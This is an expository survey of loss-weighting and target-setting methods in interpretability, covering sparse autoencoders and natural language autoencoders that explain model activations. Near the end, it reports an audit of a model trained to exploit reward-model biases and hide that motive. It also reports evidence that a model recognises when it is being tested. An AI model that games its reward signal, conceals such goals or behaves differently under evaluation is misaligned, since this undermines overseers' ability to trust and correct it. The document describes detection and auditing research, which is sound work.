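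*CITYMPC* (2026), a model of how radio signals travel through cities, lists this replacement among the remedies for a failure it calls task abandonment. One of the model's seven tasks is to predict which signal paths exist. In successful runs, σ for this task ended near 0.0001, which means a weight of about 100 million. The researchers excluded runs in which it ended above 0.001. A likely explanation for the failure is that the network had not learned the task well, so σ stayed high. The researchers instead attribute it to σ growing without limit, which is less likely because the log term penalizes large σ.

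### Hard to predict and unimportant

A high σ lowers a task's weight. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, describes this as an advantage when the labels are noisy. The weighting makes statistical sense because noisy labels reveal less about the parameters that the tasks share. But the property a researcher most needs may be hard to predict. *U-Fair* (2025), a study of depression detection, notes that a high σ marks a difficult task and keeps the model from optimizing for it.

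Suppose a shared network predicts two properties from a language model's activations. Its error is 0.02 for what language a text is in and 0.5 for whether the speaker is lying. Unreliable labels account for 0.45 of the lying error, and that part can't be removed. The weights are 25 for language and 1 for lying. Learning everything that can be learned about lying would lower the weighted loss by 0.05, the same amount as cutting the language error from 0.020 to 0.018.

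σ also rises when the network is too weak. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained a small network to fit a complicated function with no noise at all. Even with the largest dataset, σ ended at 0.173 instead of zero, and adding noise of 0.1 raised it only to 0.196. A low weight may therefore mean that the network has not learned a property yet, and the low weight then slows the learning further.

Weighting by predictability can do the opposite of a rule designed for interpretability. If each entry of an activation had its own σ, the entries with the largest remaining errors would get the smallest weights. Cui and colleagues' interpretability rule gives larger weights to entries that vary more, which often have larger errors too.

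### A tumor classifier with concept heads

In *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization*, Graziani, Otálora and colleagues (2020) used uncertainty weighting to make a network rely on features that doctors recognize. The network decides whether an image of breast lymph node tissue contains a tumor. Linear heads on its last shared layer also predict the average area of the cell nuclei, their number, and the contrast of the image's texture. Another head, which is adversarial, predicts which medical center the image came from. Its gradient reaches the shared layers with the sign reversed, which trains them to make the center hard to predict. Otherwise, the network might rely on differences in staining between centers.

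The table shows AUC on images from a center that contributed no training images. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random tumor image higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Without extra heads, the AUC was 0.868.

| Extra heads | All weights 1 | Learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 0.560 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Contrast | 0.883 | 0.876 |
| Center | 0.884 | 0.871 |
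| Count, center | 0.623 | 0.890 |
| Area, count, center | 0.490 | 0.864 |
| All four | 0.686 | 0.825 |

Learned weights prevented the collapses that occurred with equal weights and gave results that varied much less between runs. But equal weights did better in four of the seven combinations on images from centers that had contributed to training. Giving every loss a weight of 1 is also a weak baseline because the losses have different scales.

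It is less clear that the concepts themselves helped. A head trained to predict random numbers gave an AUC of 0.879 on the new center, between the network without extra heads and the best result. Good tumor detection also did not mean that the network had learned the concepts. With only the count head added, the network predicted the count well, with an R² (the same scale as FVE) of 0.88. The network with both the count and center heads had the same AUC of 0.890, but its R² for the count levelled off at about −0.63, worse than guessing the mean. Because the count was standardized, this corresponds to a squared error of about 1.6 and, at the best σ, a weight of only about 0.3.

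The adversarial head doesn't cause the runaway that a sparsity penalty does, because the shared layers push its loss up instead of down to zero. As the loss rises, σ rises too, which weakens the reversed gradient. With only this head added, accuracy at identifying the center fell from 0.53 to 0.29 during training.

Two recent concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then derive an answer from them, use fixed weights for their main loss terms. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) offers a learned noise level only within the concept loss, for datasets that don't record annotator disagreement. Noise has a clear meaning there because people can disagree about whether a concept applies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests concept weights from 0.1 to 3 on small photographs. Lower weights made the final answers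 more accurate, but the concept predictions became slightly worse at 0.1. The paper recommends a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 as a compromise.

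## Holding sparsity at a chosen target

A researcher can cap one loss term and minimize the other instead of choosing how to weight them. In the one-latent example, R = (1 − f)² and S = f. If S is capped at 0.4, R is lowest at f = 0.4, where it equals 0.36. The weighted loss R + λS reaches the same point with λ = 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2, so the target implies a weight, but the researcher doesn't need to know it in advance. If the activation were 2 instead of 1, the same target would imply a λ of 3.2.

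Matching losses or gradients left this latent at 0, at 1 or wherever it started. Setting a target of 0.4 brings it to 0.4 from any starting point.

The usual sparsity target for SAEs is L0, the number of active latents, because its meaning doesn't depend on the size of the activations. Researchers either build a limit on L0 into the SAE or adjust the sparsity weight during training until L0 reaches the target.

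### Limits built into the SAE

The simplest built-in limit is the K of a TopK SAE. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest of which had 16 million latents. At the same L0, the TopK SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than standard SAEs and about as well as gated SAEs.

TopK causes no shrinkage because it limits the number of active latents, not the sum of their strengths. Suppose three latents have true strengths of 5, 1 and 0.15, and only one may stay active. TopK keeps the first at 5. An L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from every strength, so silencing the second latent takes a λ of at least 2, which lowers the first to 4. With an L1 penalty, a stricter target therefore means more shrinkage. The drawback of TopK is that many latents can die. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90%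 of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used countermeasures.

TopK keeps the K largest strengths for each token, whereas the method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the K × B largest strengths across a batch of B tokens. Suppose K is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with strengths 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the other with strengths 5, 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8 and 7 for the first and only 5 for the second.

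*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of the sparsity weight λ that each implies. Under TopK, each token has its own λ, set to whatever value leaves K latents active. Under BatchTopK, all tokens in a batch share one λ, so activating an extra latent requires the same minimum improvement in reconstruction for every token.

Selecting across a batch is awkward after training, because a token's active latents would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The usual solution, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows, is to estimate a threshold from the training batches and keep every strength above it. In the example, any threshold between 2 and 5 gives the same result as BatchTopK. But a threshold doesn't guarantee a particular L0, and the average number of active latents per token can drift from K on text unlike the training data.

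### Rules that adjust the sparsity weight

A standard SAE has no built-in limit on L0, so controlling L0 means adjusting the L1 weight. To keep L0 steady during fine-tuning, Karvonen added a simple rule that multiplies the weight by 0.999 at each step if L0 is below the target and by 1.001 otherwise. The weight can double in about 693 steps, so it could double ten times in the roughly 7,300 steps of a 15-million-token fine-tuning run. Karvonen found the rule effective and stable.

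The rule makes the same size correction whether L0 is off by one latent or by a hundred, and it keeps changing the weight even when L0 is on target. It can also overshoot, because an SAE takes many training steps to adjust to a new weight. If L0 is too high, the weight keeps rising while L0 falls, and by the time L0 reaches the target, the weight is too large. Smaller corrections reduce the overshoot but take longer to bring L0 to the target.

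In the one-latent example, suppose f follows its gradient while λ changes at a relative rate of k(f − 0.4), so that λ rises when f is above 0.4 and falls when f is below it. Near the target, λ approaches 1.2 smoothly if k is below 5/6. If k is larger, the faster adjustment makes λ overshoot and oscillate before settling.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more careful controller for SynthSAEBench, where they wanted to compare SAE designs at the same L0. It multiplies the original sparsity weight by a number m, which changes after every batch:

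1. Update a smoothed L0, written ℓ̄, as 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the L0 of the current batch.
2. Update a smoothed rate of change, r, as 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the latest change in ℓ̄.
3. Compute the size of the adjustment, Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |ℓ̄ − ℓ\*| / ℓ\*), where ℓ\* is the target. The factor g is 0.01 if L0 is already moving toward the target, which means that (ℓ̄ − ℓ\*) × r is negative, and 1 otherwise.
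4. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if ℓ̄ is above the target or by 1 − Δ if it is below, and keep m between 0.01 and 100.

The function tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1, so the correction is small when the error is small and stays limited as the error grows. If the target is 25 and the smoothed L0 stays at 30, m grows by 0.029% per step and doubles in about 2,400 steps. If the smoothed L0 stays at 26, doubling takes about 6,100 steps.

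Once L0 starts to fall, g makes the adjustments 100 times smaller, so m barely changes while the SAE catches up. This reduces overshoot. If L0 stalls before reaching the target, g returns to 1. The smoothing adds its own delay of roughly 100 batches, which is short compared with the about 195,000 steps in each run. The learning rate falls to zero over the last third of training, so corrections made near the end have little effect on L0.

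A similar rule can hold the wrong quantity at its target. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents whole steps of a language model's written reasoning instead of single tokens. One model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and produces a sparse vector. A second model reconstructs the current step's text from that vector and the earlier text, so the vector needs to contain only what is new. The loss is the cross-entropy on the step's words plus an L1 penalty weighted by λ. After each window of training steps, λ rises by 1% if the average L1 was above the target and falls by 1% if it was below, within fixed bounds, so doubling λ takes about 70 windows.

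The target was an L1 of 10, which can mean ten entries at 1 or a thousand at 0.01. In practice, 29% of the entries were active in the version based on a Qwen model and 16% in the one based on Llama. An L1 target also allows the rescaling trick described earlier, where the strengths shrink and the decoder compensates. Yang and colleagues limited this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry, which obscures very small strengths.

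All three rules fail to remove shrinkage when they act through an L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used their controller on JumpReLU SAEs, which largely avoid shrinkage because each latent has its own threshold and strengths above it pass through unchanged.

Adjusting a weight has another limitation that TopK doesn't share. The SAE is still training on a weighted sum at any moment, so if the target lies in a dent in the trade-off front, no weight holds the SAE there. L0 would tend to jump from one side of the dent to the other.

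### Fixing the fidelity instead

An earlier method of this kind, GECO, has the roles reversed. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, developed it for variational autoencoders, which turn an image into a probability distribution over codes and rebuild the image from a sample. The usual loss adds the reconstruction error to the KL divergence between that distribution and a standard bell curve, which measures how much information the code carries. GECO limits the reconstruction error to κ² and minimizes the KL divergence, using the loss

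KL + λ(‖x − x̂‖² − κ²).

The weight λ now multiplies the fidelity term. It is updated by a multiplicative factor that depends on a moving average of the amount in brackets. λ rises while the error is above the limit, so training concentrates on reconstruction, and falls when the error drops below it, so the model compresses the code. Because λ changes only by multiplication, it stays positive.

Rezende and Viola argue that a limit on the error is easier to choose than a weight, because people can look at a rebuilt image and judge whether it is good enough. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) makes the same argument. In one test on small photographs, the researchers trained a model in the usual way and then used its final error as the limit for GECO. The second model reached the same error with a lower KL divergence, so it used less information to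 produce equally good images.

Choosing the limit still takes some work. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) sets it by hand, at a log-probability of −61,000 for one set of images and −4,500 for another. If the model can't reach the limit, λ grows for as long as training continues.

To fix an SAE's fidelity and minimize L0, a researcher would have to choose a target value for a metric such as FVE or the rise in cross-entropy. It isn't obvious what value is good enough, because nobody can judge a reconstructed activation by looking at it.

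### When the target is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0, the number of latents active per input, has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low produces wrong latents. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, where fewer active latents give a simpler description but a worse reconstruction.

Their smallest test used artificial activations made from five orthogonal directions. Each direction was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2.0, and one was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2.0 learned all five directions. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0. The latents for those four directions each picked up a component of the fifth. When the correlation was negative,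 they picked up a negative component, and without any correlation they stayed correct.

Most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together in text. If L0 is too low, a latent for French poetry could therefore include a small amount of the negative Harry Potter direction, which doesn't correspond to any concept.

The mixing happens because it improves the reconstruction. Suppose two directions each have a strength of 1 when active, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. The first direction is active alone on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest.

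| Latent's direction | Squared error, first alone | Squared error, both active | Average over all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First direction only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixture of the two, 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correct latent always misses the second direction. The mixed one is slightly wrong everywhere but has less than half the error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for any number of directions. Suppose a direction is active on some tokens but its latent falls below the cutoff. Tilting another active latent toward that direction by a small amount ε reduces the error on those tokens in proportion to ε, but increases the error on other tokens only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε, the reduction outweighs the increase, so training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there.

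This proof assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts positive mixing whenever two directions occur together, so it can't explain the negative components or why uncorrelated directions stayed separate. The trained SAEs did have offsets, which can supply the average contribution of a missing direction. That would leave only the correlated part for the latents to pick up.

A larger test had 50 directions and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE with the right directions and the same L0 had an MSE of 4.88. The correct SAE is therefore not on the Pareto front for reconstruction and sparsity, and anyone comparing their reconstruction at equal L0 would reject it. An L0 of 18 also made some latents wrong but left many correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected all of them.

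Whether L0 reaches the target from above or below also affects what the SAE learns. When the researchers lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct directions, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. A controller that lets L0 fall too far below the target may therefore cause errors that later corrections don't fix, which is a reason to approach the target from above.

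Yang and colleagues also found evidence against very strict targets in real reasoning text. They described each entry of the sparse vector by the text patterns that activate it, then tested how well those patterns predicted when the entry was active. The table gives F1 scores for the Qwen version. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted activations that occur) with recall (the share of actual activations that the patterns predict).

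| L1 target | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 36.8 |

The loosest target gave the most predictable entries on all three datasets. Yang and colleagues think a strict target forces several concepts into one entry. If so, a penalty meant to make the description easier to read can have the opposite effect.

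### Estimating the right L0

For a real network the true L0 is unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes checking the decoder for signs of mixing by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions. A similarity of 0 means two directions are at right angles. If two latents that should be unrelated each contain a component of 0.3 from the same third direction, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the test with 50 directions, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

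Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200, averaged over more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs whose L0 the researchers could find had fewer than 100 active latents. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs that Karvonen trained from scratch had 20 to 160 active latents, so they would also be too sparse by this standard.

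The measure is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, which included its minimum. There may also be no single correct L0. On layer 12, some latents seemed to mix concepts less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more, probably because one threshold can't suit every latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, degraded less at high L0.

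The method also depends on the true directions being nearly at right angles. If a network represents related concepts with similar directions, a correct SAE would have higher similarity between its directions than one that artificially separated them.

Finding the lowest point requires training a series of SAEs. An alternative method searches for it within one run, changing L0 every 100 steps and using the resulting change in similarity to choose the next adjustment. This worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The similarity responds slowly to a change in L0, so the search easily overshoots, and an SAE can't fully recover if L0 drops too low.

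### Results when the true features are known

SynthSAEBench tests targets on artificial data that is closer to a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 directions, or features, in a space with 768 dimensions, so the features overlap slightly. A few are active on a large share of samples, but most are rarely active. About two-thirds belong to trees, such as one containing "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. Random correlations also link features across the trees. On average, 34 features are active at once.

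The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. The researchers trained five SAE designs with L0 targets from 15 to 45, using five random seeds for each. They treated every latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction.

Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision. A latent that is active more often misses fewer occurrences of its feature but gives more false alarms. The best L0 therefore depends partly on the use. Monitoring a model for a dangerous concept may call for a higher L0 than collecting clean examples of it. Gao and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff on GPT-2. With more active latents, simple text patterns explained the latents less well, but individual latents matched known concepts such as sentiment better, up to a point.

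For most designs, an L0 of about 25 worked well, below the true 34. This fits a result in *Sparse but Wrong*, where an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features did best near an L0 of 7.6. That is the average number of active features among the 25 most common, while the average across all 50 was 11. The correct L0 therefore depends on the size of the SAE as well as on the network.

No design did well on every measure at every L0. The best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features. JumpReLU and BatchTopK gave similar results.

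Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstructions. Their loss adds up several reconstruction errors, one for each of a series of nested groups. Here the groups were the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096, and each had to reconstruct the activation on its own:

L = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖².

The first 128 latents appear in all four terms, so training pushes them toward common, general concepts that are useful without the rest. A latent near the end appears only in the last term, so it can specialize. The terms compete even though they measure the same thing in the same units and all have a weight of 1, because the early latents that work best as a small group aren't the ones that would give the full SAE the lowest error. At an L0 of 15, many Matryoshka latents were almost never active and the quality dropped.

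Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but poor latents. This design picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used K latents. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, while the other designs explained less. But the Matching Pursuit latents matched the true features less well, apparently because the SAE was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Holding L0 at a target doesn't prevent this, since every design had the same number of active latents.

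### Description length

If neither a low L0 nor a good reconstruction identifies the best SAE, one alternative is to measure the whole cost of a description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that needs the fewest bits to describe an activation to a given accuracy. For an SAE with D latents, the cost is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

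where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ D is the number needed to say which latent it belongs to. A wider SAE usually reaches the same accuracy with fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify.

With B = 7, a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. An SAE with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but it would explain nothing. The paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits for this SAE, apparently because the calculation multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three, though by a much smaller margin than the paper's figure implies, and it is the only one that loses information, since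 it explains 93% of the variance.

Description length can also discourage an SAE from splitting concepts unnecessarily. Suppose concepts A and B are each active on 20% of tokens. An SAE can use two latents, one for each concept, or three, one each for A alone, B alone and both together. The second option always has a lower L0 because it needs one latent instead of two when both concepts are present. The table shows the average total bits needed to specify which latents are active.

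| How often both are active | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% of tokens (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 18% of tokens | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 0.96 |

Minimizing L0 would split the concepts in both cases. Minimizing bits splits them only when both are active on at least about 9% of tokens, because only then does the extra latent save bits overall.

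Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by comparing SAEs that had different widths but the same reconstruction error. The widest, sparsest SAE had latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest had latents for small spots. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which different digits can share.

The method is used to choose among trained SAEs, not as a training loss, and it works only if they have nearly the same reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* objects that this requirement makes the method unsuitable for choosing L0 at a given width, because changing L0 also changes the error. As with GECO, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable before looking for the shortest description.

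The formula also sets a trade-off between the total number of latents and the number active on each token. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling the total adds one bit for each of the 65 active latents, about as many bits as three more active latents would add. That trade-off is right for transmitting activations, but a person who has to read the descriptions might find three extra latents on every token much less trouble than 25,000 new ones to interpret.

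## Text explanations trained to reconstruct activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a sparsity penalty because a cap on text length limits the description. Training still has to balance reconstruction against readability, and no term in the standard recipe rewards the text for being true.

### One training step

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both models from copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a complete copy, prompted to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces the embedding of one token in the prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation, and a learned matrix and offset convert its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

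The researchers scale every activation h to length 1 before computing errors. If ĥ also has length 1, the squared error is

e = ‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so only the direction counts. Each training step has four parts:

1. The verbalizer samples several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a ĥ, which gives an error e.
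3. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression to lower these errors.
4. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, with −e as the reward.

The reconstructor can learn from ordinary gradients because ĥ changes smoothly with its parameters. The verbalizer can't, because its output is a series of discrete word choices and no gradient flows through them. Reinforcement learning gets around this by making explanations more likely if they scored well. For open models, the researchers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares explanations of the same activation. An explanation with reward rᵢ has the advantage

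Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and the update makes it more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative.

The two models have separate parameters, so their losses don't need to be weighted against each other. Only the verbalizer's objective has competing terms: the reward and a KL penalty.

### What the warm start supplies

An untrained copy of the target model outputs nonsense when given a late-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut text snippets off at random points, computed the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.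 This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The style of the descriptions, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through the rest of training.

Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what the target model represents, and they include names and details that a single activation may not contain. A verbalizer that has to produce such details from the activation alone probably learns to guess them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases.

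### What the KL penalty protects

During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer maximizes the average of

r(h, z) − β log [π(z|h) / π₀(z|h)],

where π(z|h) is the probability that it writes the text z for the activation h, π₀ is the same probability right after the warm start, and β is a fixed loss weight. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), measures the divergence from the base model instead.

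This objective has a known solution. If the reconstructor stays fixed, the best verbalizer writes each text with a probability proportional to

π₀(z|h) × exp(r(h, z)/β).

Suppose β is 0.01 and the warmed-up verbalizer is a million times less likely to write a particular garbled text than a fluent one. The garbled text becomes equally likely only if its error is about 0.14 lower, so the penalty discourages strange text but doesn't rule it out.

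The formula also shows why the penalty does nothing for truth. Suppose the warmed-up verbalizer gives the right name in 10% of its explanations and one particular wrong name in 20%. If the reconstructor rebuilds the activation equally well from both, their rewards are equal and the ratio stays at 1 to 2. If the wrong name happens to give an error 0.02 lower, the ratio becomes about 1 to 15. (GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the effective β, but texts with equal rewards still keep their ratio.)

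Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can be fluent and identify an activation yet still describe it wrongly. The warm start and the penalty keep the text in fluent English, and good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation.

### The logarithm in the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the logarithm of the error, so the reward becomes −log e. As with the detached ratio, equal percentage reductions then count equally, so halving an error of 0.2 raises the reward as much as halving an error of 0.8.

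GRPO already evens out differences in scale between activations because it divides by each group's standard deviation, but the logarithm still changes the comparison within a group. The table shows the advantages for four explanations of one activation.

| Error e | Advantage with reward −e | Advantage with reward −log e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
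| 0.9 | −1.67 | −1.55 |

With the logarithm, the best explanation gets more credit, the worst gets a slightly smaller penalty, and the third is rated mildly bad instead of mildly good. If all four errors were close together, the two columns would be almost the same.

The researchers added the logarithm to the fidelity term because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B are far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. They now scale every activation to length 1, so the logarithm no longer serves that purpose. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training and slightly lowered some scores, but the text was substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE. One possible reason is that the logarithm concentrates credit on the text that reconstructs best, even if that text is odd. Changing the form of the fidelity term can therefore affect legibility even when the weight on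 the KL penalty stays the same.

### What reconstruction training achieves

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The Claude NLAs finished training with an FVE of 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

The explanations also became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could use them to recover facts about the context, and scores rose for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

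Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA can reveal information that its target model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the document.

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An investigating agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause. With only an NLA and conversation with the model, the agent could succeed without seeing the training data.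 In a typical successful run, the agent drew out a strange habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found explanations that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help.

The advantage depended on the setting. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agent found. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned specific biases.

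In another audit, NLA explanations showed that an early version of Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian well before it replied in Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers only needed the explanations to give them a lead, which they could check independently.

Such checks are harder for claims about the model's beliefs. On safety evaluations, NLA explanations mention being tested more often than they do in ordinary use, and they mention it less often when researchers make the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented that the prompt looks artificial, so these results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

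### How often the claims are false

In the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in explanations stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality fell. They had expected training to reduce false claims, because deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

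Lek and colleagues found a worse trend when they trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into one index. Over training, its correlation with FVE was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. These correlations show that better reconstruction didn't prevent false claims, but they don't prove that it produced them, because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other.

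Over the same period, the explanations came to carry more specific information, even as more of their claims were unsupported. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts that had opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a language model who lent the book, giving it an explanation of either the right text or its counterpart. The difference in the log-probability of the correct answer between the two cases rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates.

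### Starting from false explanations

If reconstruction favors true descriptions, it should correct an NLA that starts with false ones. Lek and colleagues and Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, both cite an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested this. The researchers asked Claude for its usual guesses for one warm start and, for the other, for statements that were related to the text but entirely false. They kept the rest of the training the same, then had a language model judge how many claims fitted the text.

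| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but its explanations remained about a tenth as plausible. The ordinary NLA's explanations lost nearly two-thirds of their plausibility. These rates depend on the judge and the training set. Lek and colleagues found support for about 16% of the claims in the explanations from their own NLA for the same model.

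This is partly because Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when the researchers had told it to make everything up. The last paragraph of an explanation, which is typically about the final token, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA that learned from these final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have carried information, because they varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn.

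In a further run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. Training for reconstruction removed it within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement-learning steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses up limited space and gives the reconstructor no information, but a false statement can still be useful if it changes with the activation.

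### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. It used a language model to change one specific claim in an explanation from the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the reconstructor again. The score was the cosine similarity between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

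The original explanations scored 0.84, but only 4.2% of the 1,517 claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. A claim counts as grounded if the reconstructor relied on it, whether or not the claim is true.

The edits have to be precise for this test to work. When another language model made the edits, only 68.4% changed one claim and nothing else. The rest usually rewrote too much, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The editor used for the reported figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

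The figure of roughly 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a particular topic, the method recovered it only 28% of the time. Many of the details also seem to be missing from the activation, since probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject.

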